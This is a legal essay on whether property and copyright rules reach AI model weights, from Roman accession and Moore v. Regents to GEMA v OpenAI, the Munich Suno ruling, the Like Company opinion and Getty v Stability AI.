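Weights also differ from oil and coats because people can copy them. A court could give every author a complete working model and still leave the developer with one. The weights would then no longer sell for $1 billion, because that price depends on few people having the file. Without such an order, a share's value would still depend on whether its owners could stop others from copying the weights, and even the developers' rights in them are uncertain.

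## A patient's cells and a poem on parchment: whether property rules reach information

Oil, grain and beaver skins are physical, so once they have been blended or made into a coat, nobody can use them for anything else. The text of a novel, however, can be used to train a hundred models while the novelist keeps her manuscript, so the old rules on transformed and mixed goods may not apply to text at all.

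### Golden letters on another person's parchment

Roman jurists considered a similar problem, in which a man writes on someone else's parchment. Gaius held that the manuscript belonged to the owner of the parchment, even if the letters were in gold. Justinian kept the rule and compared writing on parchment to a building on land. In his example, Titius writes a poem, a history or a speech on your parchment, and you own the manuscript. But if Titius got the parchment in good faith, you must pay the cost of the writing to get it back from him.

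The opposite rule applied to paintings, so the painter owned the board. Justinian thought it ridiculous that a picture by Apelles or Parrhasius, two celebrated Greek painters, should go to the owner of a worthless board. Gaius had admitted it was hard to find a good reason for the difference. One possible reason is that Titius can write out his poem again on a fresh sheet, whereas a painter who loses the board loses the picture.

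The parchment rule settled who owned one object. Owning the parchment did not let you stop Titius from reciting the poem or writing it out again. Titius could not stop anyone else from copying it either, because Roman law had nothing like copyright.

If the rule covered information as well as objects, a developer that trained a model on rented computers would lose the weights to whoever owned the disks. Storage companies do not claim their customers' files on that ground. Grimmelmann and Mulligan's *Data Property* quotes Dropbox's terms: "Your Stuff is yours".

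The modern American rule, in section 202 of the Copyright Act, is that transferring an object that embodies a work does not by itself transfer the copyright, and transferring the copyright does not by itself transfer the object. For example, buying printed books did not by itself give Anthropic their copyrights. The rule also limits what an author can claim. If a court found that a model's weights contained a copy of *Harry Potter*, J. K. Rowling's copyright would support only claims for money and control. It would not make her the owner of the disks that hold the weights, just as it does not make her the owner of pirated paperbacks.

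### The author still has the book

Economists call a thing rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Barrel hoops are rival, and since George Wetherbee and the landowners could not both have them, Justice Cooley needed a rule for deciding who got them. The novelist and the developer can both use a novel at the same time, which makes it non-rival, so training does not force a court to choose between them.

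Accession therefore does not end a copyright. Under section 950 of the German Civil Code, the maker of a new thing takes it free of earlier rights in the material, but the rule covers only material that has gone into the product, and a novel used in training remains where it was. The code also defines a thing as a physical object, which, as Grimmelmann and Mulligan note, excludes intellectual property. German courts could therefore apply section 950 to texts and weights only by analogy. French law removes that obstacle by treating copyrights and patents as movable property. However, training uses the text and leaves the copyright intact, so the copyright does not become part of the weights.

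Accession alone does not give the copyright holder the weights either. Unlike the owner of the pressed grapes, an author who asks for the weights still has her work and is asking for something more.

She may still lose income if readers ask a chatbot for a story in her style instead of buying her next novel, even though her manuscript is safe. Copyright exists largely because copying can hurt an author without depriving her of the original. But lost sales are a reason to award damages or stop the copying, not to transfer ownership of a file to which half a million other authors also contributed.

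The non-rivalry argument is weaker against the owner of a secret. If a manufacturer's confidential recipe ends up in a model that reproduces it for the public, the manufacturer still has the recipe, but the recipe has lost most of its value. Trade secret law addresses that loss directly.

### John Moore's spleen

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California had to decide how far ownership of living cells extends, when laboratories can copy them almost as freely as text. The case had not gone to trial, so the court assumed that the facts John Moore alleged were true.

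Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In October 1976 his doctor at the UCLA Medical Center, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore consented. Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, had already arranged to get pieces of the spleen for research, but neither told him. Until 1983 Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him his health required it. When Moore asked whether the samples had commercial value, he was told they had none.

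By August 1979 Golde had turned some of Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The cells produced unusually large amounts of certain immune-system proteins, which made the genes for those proteins easier to find. The university obtained a patent on the cell line in 1984. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in the biotechnology firm Genetics Institute, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. The drug company Sandoz later added $110,000. Moore sued for conversion, the wrong of interfering with another person's property, and claimed an interest in every product the defendants might make from his cells.

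Five of the seven judges rejected that claim. Justice Panelli, writing for the majority, doubted that Moore still owned the cells after the operation. No reported case supported Moore, and a California statute restricted the use of removed tissue and required its eventual destruction. Panelli did not rule out that removed cells could be property for some purposes.

He was firmer about the cell line, which he called "factually and legally distinct" from the cells in Moore's body. Cells change as they adapt to the laboratory, often ending up with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. Keeping them alive takes skill, and the patent rewarded that skill. The valuable genetic information, the genes for the proteins, is the same in everyone and was "no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in the spine".

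Panelli also worried that a win for Moore would turn other researchers' work into a "litigation lottery". A person can commit conversion without knowing it, and laboratories routinely copied cell lines and passed them on, usually for free. Each recipient would have to find out whether the original patient had agreed.

Moore could still sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests. A doctor who wants a patient's cells for research may, perhaps unconsciously, recommend a procedure for that reason, and a reasonable patient would want to know. This claim survived because it concerned how Golde obtained Moore's consent and did not require Moore to own anything Golde made afterwards.

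### What the dissenters would have allowed

Justice Broussard thought the majority should have started with Moore's rights before the operation. A patient may then decide what will happen to the organ, and Golde's concealment took that decision from Moore. Broussard added that if a drug company had stolen the cells from the UCLA laboratory, nobody would doubt it had committed conversion. He accepted that Moore's damages might not include the value of the patent. An innocent later user would also keep the value of its own work, much as an honest taker of timber did under Justice Miller's rules.

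Justice Mosk wanted Moore to receive a share of the profits. He argued that a cell line mainly prolongs the life of the original cells, and that there was no evidence this one made more of the valuable proteins than Moore's own cells had. He conceded that the cell line was "primarily the product of defendants' inventive effort", but said it would not have existed without Moore. He suggested that a record of the patient's consent could accompany each sample to protect innocent researchers.

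Mosk called the consent claim a "paper tiger". To win, Moore would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable leukaemia patient with a grossly enlarged spleen would have refused the operation. Even a successful claim would only protect a patient's power to refuse, without giving him a right to consent in return for a share of the proceeds. The claim also applied directly to Golde alone, since the university and the companies were not Moore's doctors. Broussard thought the claim was stronger because it covered the years of later visits as well as the operation.

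Much of the majority's reasoning would help a developer. Most of what a model gets from a novel, such as grammar and general knowledge, is not unique to that novel, just as the protein genes were not unique to Moore. Training also changes a text far more than a laboratory changes a cell. The reasoning applies less well to a memorised novel, because only Rowling wrote her sentences and Llama 3.1 70B can repeat them almost unchanged. Mosk described a cell line as the original cells kept alive. That description fits *Harry Potter* well, but it hardly fits *Sandman Slim*, because the model memorised very little of that book.

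Two parts of the reasoning apply poorly to model weights. Panelli relied on a patent as proof that the cell line was an invention, but bare weights are not patentable. He also refused to impose strict liability on researchers, whereas copyright law already makes people liable for innocent copying. Ownership would still add to that liability, because an owner could reclaim the weights from anyone who held them, while a copyright holder can object only to particular acts such as copying and distribution.

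The consent claim would rarely help a novelist, who has no relationship with the developer like a patient's with a doctor. It may work better for people who hand over their data in confidence, such as patients whose hospital secretly plans to sell their records for training. They would sue the hospital for concealing the plan, and they would not need to own the model.

### Canavan disease and the HeLa cells

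In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc.* (2003), a federal judge in southern Florida followed *Moore* on conversion. The case concerned Canavan disease, a fatal genetic disorder most common in Ashkenazi Jewish families. From the late 1980s, affected families gave the researcher Reuben Matalon blood, urine and autopsy samples. They and several charities also gave him money and access to a registry of Canavan families around the world. Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993. His hospital patented it four years later, then restricted testing and charged royalties. The families had expected affordable tests and research that anyone could use.

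Judge Moreno held that people who give tissue for research keep no property rights in it. He wrote that a continuing right to the results "would cripple medical research". He also rejected the kind of consent claim that had allowed Moore's case to proceed, because Matalon was not the families' doctor.

The registry is the closest thing in the case to a training dataset. The families lost their claim to it on the narrower ground that they had not alleged any conditions on how Matalon could use it. The trade secret claim failed for a similar reason. A hospital or publisher that supplies data under written restrictions would be in a better position.

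One claim, unjust enrichment, survived the motion to dismiss. It allows a person to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for someone else to keep without paying. The Florida court saw the families as collaborators who had invested time and resources in the search, and it held that the hospital's enrichment could be unjust despite a patent. The parties later settled on terms that let the hospital keep charging for tests but let scientists looking for a cure use the gene without paying. The ruling would be most useful to people who knowingly helped a developer build a dataset, such as volunteers who labelled medical scans for what they thought was a public project. It would be less useful to an author whose book a developer downloaded without her knowledge, because she was not a collaborator.

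The estate of Henrietta Lacks also relied on unjust enrichment. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from her cancer without her knowledge, and she died that year. According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *Significant Research Advances Enabled by HeLa Cells*, in 1952 these became the first human cells that could grow and divide endlessly in a laboratory. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sold products based on the cells, and the company settled in 2023 on confidential terms. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland allowed a similar claim against the drug company Ultragenyx to go ahead. The settlement and the preliminary ruling suggest that a claim for money can have value decades after the taking, even where a claim of ownership seems unlikely to succeed, though neither establishes that the estate owns the cells.

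### Owning data by controlling a copy

Grimmelmann and Mulligan argue that data can be property in a limited sense. They begin with Kyle Goodwin, who filmed sports events and kept backup copies on the website MegaUpload. In 2012 the US government had the site's servers disconnected, around the time Goodwin's own hard drive failed. He needed a right to retrieve his films, and his copyright did not help because nobody had copied them.

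Under their proposal, a person owns data if she controls at least one copy. Anyone who wrongfully deprives her of every copy commits conversion, as if he had destroyed her car. Deleting one copy when she has another, or temporarily locking her out, is a lesser wrong. But she has no power over copies that other people control.

American courts disagree about whether someone can sue for conversion of electronic data. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company ended an agent's contract and cut off his access to emails and customer records on its computers. New York's highest court allowed him to sue for conversion even though the company owned the machines. Grimmelmann and Mulligan report that courts in Arkansas and Massachusetts also accept such claims, while courts applying the law of Texas, Tennessee, Georgia and Wisconsin have refused them.

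Courts also disagree about whether the owner must have lost access to the data. North Carolina requires that loss, which would defeat the claim of an author who still has her manuscript. A federal court in Washington State let a claim proceed without it. Even there, federal copyright law would probably displace a state-law claim that concerned only the copying of a novel. The disagreement matters more to owners of factual records, which copyright does not protect.

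Grimmelmann and Mulligan do not want to fill that gap. In one of their examples, a customer finds a bookshop's USB stick on the counter, copies the shop's inventory list from it and puts it back. He may be liable for taking a trade secret. If the stick held only public-domain novels, he would not be liable for anything, because the shop would still have its files and the stick would be unharmed.

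They apply the same approach to *Moore*. In their view, Moore gave up his physical cells and had not invented the cell line, but he still possessed the genetic information in his body, as did relatives who shared some of it. They see the wrong in how Golde gained access to that information. They also write that data property forbids taking information from someone's copy without permission, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that it creates no new liability for copying. Their theory is more consistent if other rules, such as a doctor's duties or the laws against hacking, decide when access is wrongful.

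For weights, data property would mostly protect developers. A former employee who wiped a company's only copy of a model would have converted it. But the right would not stop someone who had lawfully received the weights from copying them. The theory might also make a developer the owner of a copy of a novel its model had memorised. Grimmelmann and Mulligan borrow copyright's idea of a copy as an object from which people can perceive the work, directly or with a machine. If weights that can be used to reproduce *Harry Potter* meet that description, Meta controls a copy of the book, and only copyright limits what it may do with that copy.

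The people the data describe would not own the data either. A doctor who keeps a patient's records would own the data in them, and the patient would have to rely on privacy law, which regulators have sometimes applied to models as well as to records.

Innocent recipients would do much better than the timber buyer in *Woodenware*, who had to pay in full. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would let someone who pays for wrongfully copied data keep using them unless she knew of the wrong when she acquired them. Otherwise, they argue, people would be afraid to use public-domain texts whose origins they could not trace. Panelli had the same fear about cell samples. On this view, a small firm that bought a model in good faith would be safe from a property claim, though copyright might still apply. A developer that hacked into a hospital to get its training data might have to hand over the profits that came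 from those data, but it would keep the weights.

### A list of subscribers in England

English judges have been reluctant to treat data as something a person can possess. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a publisher's database of subscribers refused to release it until the publisher paid the firm's fees. A garage has a similar right, called a lien, to keep a car until the customer pays for the repairs. The Court of Appeal refused to extend that right to a database, because a lien depends on possession and nobody can possess an intangible thing. Moore-Bick gave the leading judgment, although he had been willing in *Glencore* to adapt the old rules to new mixtures of oil.

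Parliament has since removed one obstacle with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law that December. English law traditionally divided personal property into things people can possess, such as cars, and rights they can enforce only by legal action, such as debts. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it fits neither description. The Act does not list what qualifies, so the courts must decide. It also does not provide that anyone can possess a database, and *Your Response* still stands.

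The Law Commission for England and Wales, which proposed the reform, was thinking mainly of crypto-tokens and treated rivalry as a central feature of the new kind of property. A bitcoin is rival because its holder cannot spend it twice, but weights are not rival because a developer can give away a copy and keep the original. Weights would therefore be hard to classify as this kind of property, as would the text of a novel. If a court did accept weights as property, their most obvious owner would be the developer that made and controls them. The Act does not give the owner of a text any right to a file made from it, so an author in England would have to rely on her copyright and prove that the weights contain a copy of her work.

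## GEMA v OpenAI and the European view of weights as copies

GEMA, the society that licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group because ChatGPT recited song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled for GEMA on most points. It held that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA thereby won a control claim over the weights, but not an order to destroy them.

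The dispute depended on two EU rules. Article 2 of the 2001 copyright directive lets authors forbid the reproduction of their works "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. The text and data mining exception, in Article 4 of a 2019 directive, allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. Germany has written both rules into its Copyright Act.

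### Nine songs and thirteen puzzles

The songs included "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and a children's song about a Christmas bakery. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained both models on the lyrics.

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used the ordinary chatbot for GPT-4, but for GPT-4o they set up custom versions with web search switched off and an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could give them correctly and in full. The chatbot reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, it mixed correct lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", it gave the chorus word for word and then a made-up verse. For "Männer", the court relied on only 15 correct words.

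"Männer" is the weakest of the nine examples. Its fifteen reproduced words are well short of the roughly 37 that extraction researchers normally require. But those researchers usually supply the text just before the passage, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied only a title, and a model is much less likely to guess four lines of a song from its title than to finish a sentence it has been given.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked the results. To show how easily a user could do this, it gave the chatbot thirteen small puzzles and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The puzzles included finding another way to say "without breath", multiplying six by six, and giving the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, which is also a German word for "new". The answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

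The court thought this example helped GEMA. The puzzles steered the chatbot to each word in turn, so a model that had never seen either song could probably have solved them, but a request for the lyrics of "Atemlos" contains almost none of them, so the model has to supply the rest. The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised all nine.

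### From a recited song to a copy in the weights

The court divided the use of a text into three phases: preparing the training material, training the model, and using the finished model. GEMA's claim about the weights concerned the training phase. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court therefore had to decide whether the weights fixed the lyrics, and whether people could perceive the lyrics through them.

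On fixation, OpenAI argued that its models held no distinct record of any song, only relationships between words learned from the whole training set. The court compared the models to MP3 and JPEG files. An MP3 file discards much of the original sound, yet EU law treats it as a copy of the music. In some JPEG files, a picture's information is scattered through the file. The court saw no reason to treat lyrics differently just because training had spread them over many weights. It did not decide how memorisation works, since it was enough that the model contained the lyrics in a form it could reproduce.

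Some scholars had argued that a copy must be distinguishable from the rest of the model. They relied partly on a case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese, because people perceive tastes differently and nobody could identify precisely what would be protected. The Munich judges pointed out that the cheese case concerned what counts as a work. Nobody doubted that the nine lyrics were works or what words they contained.

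Perceptibility was easier to establish. A song on a memory card is a copy because a device can play it, even though nobody can read the card by looking at it. Similarly, a user could read the lyrics with a chatbot, a screen and a simple prompt. The court added that a copy would exist even if retrieving the text took special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights.

### Why the mining exception did not apply

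The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle. Analysing a text for grammar, common phrases or links between meanings extracts only information, which copyright does not protect. A developer may need to copy the text to analyse it, and the exception permits those preparatory copies without payment because they do not compete with the author's own exploitation of the work.

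In the court's view, memorised lyrics were different because the models had kept the texts as well as information about them. The copies left in the weights served no further analysis, so OpenAI had not made them for the purpose of mining. OpenAI had described recitation as a rare bug that it was trying to fix, which weakened its defence on this point because an unintended copy is hard to present as one made for analysis. Article 4 also supports the court's view, since it lets a developer keep copies only for as long as mining requires, and memorised lyrics stay in the weights for as long as the model exists.

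The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would then receive nothing even though the risk of memorisation came entirely from the developer.

GEMA had used its website to opt out of text and data mining, but the ruling on the weights did not depend on the opt-out. An author who had never opted out could use the same reasoning if a model had memorised her work.

Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that developers may train under the exception as long as the training does not lead to memorisation. That is a fair reading of the decision on the nine songs. But the court also remarked, though its ruling for GEMA did not depend on this, that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. It had already noted that researchers had found no complete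 solution to the problem. Taken literally, the remark would leave very little of the exception for large language models, even for training on the many books that a model barely retains.

### Retrain, license or stop

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its language models, in whole or in part, and separately to stop reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. A filter that kept the lyrics out of the chatbot's answers might satisfy the second order but not the first, because the lyrics would still be in the weights.

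OpenAI asked for a six-month grace period. The judges refused because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier and, by OpenAI's account, training a new model takes six months. They added that OpenAI could also take a licence, but did not suggest that it could remove the lyrics from the existing weights.

GEMA did not ask the court to order the models destroyed. German copyright law allows such an order unless destruction would be disproportionate. The injunction lets OpenAI keep its files and applies only to Germany, where OpenAI stored its models on servers. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what revenue it earned, and pay damages in an amount still to be determined.

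Section 100 of the Copyright Act resembles the old rules on honest makers. It lets an infringer who acted neither intentionally nor negligently pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause it disproportionate harm. OpenAI could have used this rule to turn GEMA's control claim into a money claim, but the court held that it had been at least negligent, because it had known since 2021 that its models memorised training data. That year, researchers extracted more than 600 passages from GPT-2, and OpenAI helped confirm that they came from the training set. The unsettled law on weights did not excuse OpenAI. A developer today would find it even harder to claim ignorance of the risk.

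The judgment is not final. The music site laut.de reported on 31 July 2026 that it was still under appeal (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in its case tracker's entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

### Melodies from a music generator

The same Munich judges extended their reasoning to music on the day of the laut.de report. The American company Suno sells a program that turns short text prompts into songs. According to a summary by Conventus Law, Suno had trained it on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA sued over the compositions of six songs, but not their lyrics. When GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style as prompts, the program produced recognisable versions of the original tunes.

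Lyrics influence rhythm, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but anyone can set the same words to a completely different melody. The court therefore concluded that the melodies came from the weights. In the OpenAI case, it had said that the model took over the lyrics completely, but it no longer required this. It considered which parts of the work the model had kept, not how much of it.

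Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of its training data. That may well be true, but it did not answer a claim about six popular songs, which could be among the data the weights do hold. It would not answer a similar claim by J. K. Rowling either.

Suno's better argument was that a copy must be stable. Someone who opens an MP3 file hears the same recording every time, whereas GEMA had entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times to obtain its examples. The court replied that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, because the weights and probabilities stay the same each time. GEMA had similarly argued against OpenAI that randomness enters only when the chatbot's software chooses among tokens, and that a developer could switch that randomness off.

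This answer is sound but incomplete, because making 176 attempts weakens the evidence. If a program writes enough tunes to the same lyrics, one of them may come close to the original by luck, and GEMA chose which results to show. Trying the same procedure on songs written after the training ended would have shown how often such chance matches occur. Extraction researchers run such controls, but the court considered one matching output per work sufficient and refused to appoint an expert. Suno had offered no alternative explanation for the matches.

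Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and found that it was not fair use. It did not decide whether the weights contained copies under that law. The ruling is not final either.

### Perception or recovery

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court in the OpenAI case mistook memorisation, a bug, for an inherent feature of the technology. It affects a small part of the training data, mostly texts that appear many times, and most users never see it. The post describes weights as a compressed statistical summary, closer to facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect, than to anyone's expression. It objects in particular to the GPT-4o evidence, which came from chatbots that GEMA's lawyers had told to act as lyrics experts.

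The objection about the experts matters more for the chatbot's answers than for the weights. A court might hesitate to blame a developer for lyrics that nobody would get in ordinary use. But the instruction to act as an expert contained no lyrics, so any that came out must already have been in the model. According to the post, current versions of ChatGPT no longer give out these lyrics, but that may mean only that OpenAI has added filters.

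The court treated the collection of texts, the training and the finished model as separate phases, although *Copyright in Formaldehyde* also claims that it treated them as one act of copying. The court accepted that the exception covers preparatory copies, and it limited its order to nine lyrics. The post acknowledges that training examples are recoverable from "pathological pockets of memorisation", and GEMA's case was about those pockets.

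The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a copy. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the court for treating the possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, even when the model contains no physical copy. A reader named Damian replied beneath the Wolters Kluwer post that EU law does not limit copies to separate duplicates that people can immediately perceive. He noted that the High Court in London was applying a differently worded statute when it had just reached the opposite conclusion about an image model.

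Damian is right that a copy need not be perceptible on its own, since a song on a memory card is a copy. It is harder to decide how much help a person may need to recover the work if it is still to count as a copy. A memory card needs a player, but the same player works for every song and contributes none of the music. Someone using OpenAI's thirteen puzzles would contribute nearly everything. A useful test is therefore whether the text comes from the model or from the person questioning it. The nine lyrics pass this test because the prompts revealed so little of the text.

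Passages that a model holds but almost never produces, like much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts not to count them as copies. The Munich court's remark about full access to the weights could mean that more of the novel counts, because someone with that access can switch off random sampling and search for likely sequences. But for the passages the model is least likely to produce, that person may need a copy of the book to know what to look for. They could then confirm that the model had memorised a sentence without having recovered it from the model. The Munich judges did not have to decide whether such a sentence would be a copy.

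Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, is more concerned about the consequences. He argues that nobody can identify specific works within the weights or selectively remove memorised content, and that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the mining exception and favours closed models over open ones.

The last point follows from copyright's territorial limits. A company that keeps its weights on American servers makes no copy of them in Germany, although it may still be liable for the answers its chatbot sends there. If a developer publishes its weights, people in Germany can download them, and under the Munich court's reasoning each download makes a new copy of every memorised work. Okoń's warning about removal is serious, but it is mainly a reason to be careful about remedies and doesn't show that the lyrics are absent from the weights.

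### Like Company v Google

A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would bind courts in every member state, including those in Munich. The first case on generative AI to reach it came from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a dispute over an unauthorised summary of a story about relocating dolphins. Like Company relied on a separate EU right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

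GEMA asked the Munich court to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, partly because it thought the Hungarian court had described the technology imprecisely in its own referral. The Munich judges declined, saying they had no doubt about how to interpret EU law.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that the Court reject both training questions as inadmissible. In his view, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case.

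Szpunar nevertheless gave his views on training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He concludes that using works for training involves reproducing them, and according to the press release, the mining exception generally permits this use. He does not think the three-step test calls for a narrower reading of the exception. That test is an international rule that confines exceptions to special cases which neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He discusses the trained model separately, but warns that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

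He reads the exception as excluding works taken from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). In the Suno case, the Munich court likewise held that the company had no lawful access to recordings it obtained by defeating YouTube's protection against downloads. A European developer that trained on a pirate library would therefore struggle to rely on the exception, even if its model had memorised nothing. The downloads and training files would be unlawful copies, but that would not make the weights copies.

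Szpunar's general view is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that unavoidable memorisation takes training outside the exception altogether. It conflicts less with the decision on the nine lyrics, because accepting that training is generally lawful leaves open whether a company may keep copying a model that outputs the lyrics of a particular song.

Most of the opinion concerns how Gemini fetches news articles from the web to answer questions. Szpunar thinks an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reuses an article's wording to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider liable if such uses are inherent in its business or it has not taken credible measures against them. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026) had argued that users, not the provider, are responsible for a chatbot's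 output. The study discloses funding from Google, the defendant in the case.

Calls for restraint also came from the European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes no funding or instructions from Google or other interested parties. It called the Hungarian reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges began deliberating on the day he delivered it. If they follow him on the training questions, their judgment will not settle whether weights contain copies, and the appeal court in Munich will have to decide that without their guidance. Another German case on the mining exception, about the image dataset LAION, is before the Federal Court of Justice. Unlike the Munich appeal court, the Federal Court is a court of last resort and must generally refer unresolved questions of EU law to the Court in Luxembourg,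 so a ruling on weights may come through such a referral.

### The silver cup and the song

The Munich judgment and Justinian's reducibility test both depend on whether the original can be recovered. The owner of the silver wins if the cup can be turned back into silver, and the lyricist wins if the model can reproduce the lyrics. Justinian's test favours the developer because it would require recovering the whole training set, which Wolters Kluwer's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* describes as virtually impossible. By contrast, GEMA had to recover only recognisable parts of nine texts in Munich.

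Recovery also leads to a different result. The owner of the silver gets the cup and the smith loses it, so only one of them can win. GEMA did not become the owner of GPT-4o and cannot run or sell it. Any number of lyricists can hold the same kind of control claim over one file, because each can only forbid uses of her own text. Their claims also last only as long as the text stays memorised. If OpenAI trained a new model that did not retain the lyrics, GEMA would have no such claim over its weights, whereas the owner of the corn in *Silsbury* could claim the whisky without finding any corn in it.

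A control claim can nevertheless be worth far more than a share of the property. The per-token rate that yields $8 for the owner of a book would yield 18 cents in total for GEMA's nine lyrics, at 300 tokens each. With a control claim, GEMA can instead demand a licence fee from a company whose main alternatives are to train a new model or stop using the existing one in Germany. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA wants fees for training, for the reproduction of outputs and for what users do with them.

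## Getty Images v Stability AI: weights as an imported article

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, illustrations and video, sued Stability AI, the English company that released the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty argued that the model's weights infringed its copyright in Britain because of how Stability had made them. GEMA won its order in Munich by showing that nine song lyrics were still in OpenAI's weights, but Getty's argument did not require any of its pictures to be in Stable Diffusion's weights. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) rejected the argument in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, and Getty appealed.

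### The claims Getty dropped

Getty started with a much broader case in January 2023. It claimed that Stability had copied millions of its pictures from the web to train the model, that some of the model's images reproduced those pictures, and that Stability had infringed Getty's database right. It abandoned all three claims near the end of the trial in June 2025.

The training claim was weak because British copyright covers copying in the UK, and Getty had no evidence that any training took place there. Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg had designed the model, and the copies needed for training were made on Amazon computers outside the UK that Stability had let them use. The claim over the model's output images had become largely pointless because Stability had blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. The database claim depended on the other two.

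In December 2025, Smith dismissed the abandoned claims in a short ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Her order recorded that Getty had dropped them, so that nobody could later suggest that a court had decided them. In her main judgment, she noted that Getty might still have a case in the jurisdiction where the training took place. According to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*, Getty planned to use her findings of fact in its American suit against Stability.

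GEMA was in a better position than Getty when it sued Suno, because the Munich court ruled on training that took place in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany.

### Importing an infringing copy

Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing an "article" that they know or have reason to believe is an "infringing copy", or by selling, distributing or possessing such an article in the course of business. Importing for private and domestic use is exempt.

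Under section 27, an article made in Britain is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. An article made abroad and then imported is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement" (section 27(3)). A British shop therefore cannot defend its stock of pirated DVDs by showing that they were made legally abroad.

Getty applied this test to the weights. Training them had involved storing copies of its photographs, and doing that in Britain without permission would have infringed its copyright. The weights had entered Britain whenever somebody there downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The judge found that this had happened many times, perhaps millions.

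### A file can be an article

Stability replied that only a physical object can be an article, because nobody can import or possess pure information, and cited *Your Response v Datateam*, the case about the publisher's database. The judge held that *Your Response* concerned liens and did not settle what possession means in the Copyright Act. She reasoned that an electronic copy can be an infringing copy, and so an article, because section 17 of the Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying it. The Act dates from 1988, when people kept files on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts generally interpret statutes in the light of later technology.

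She also described cloud storage as having no physical form, which is wrong, since every file in the cloud sits on a disk in a data centre. Her better argument was that authors would otherwise lose protection whenever people dealt in copies electronically. A trader could import pirated films without risk by sending files instead of discs.

Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected Stability to challenge this part of the ruling on appeal. They thought the challenge could succeed, particularly if the appeal judges consulted the parliamentary debates on the Act. Smith had declined to consult them because she found the wording clear enough. If the challenge succeeded, Getty would lose even if it were right about everything else.

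### What the court found in the weights

The main technical findings are in paragraphs 552 to 560 of the judgment. The judge accepted Professor Brox's expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns associated with the words in captions and could not store all its training images. LAION-5B, the full dataset from which Stability drew its training images, takes up about 220 terabytes. The weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, a ratio of about 64,000 to one.

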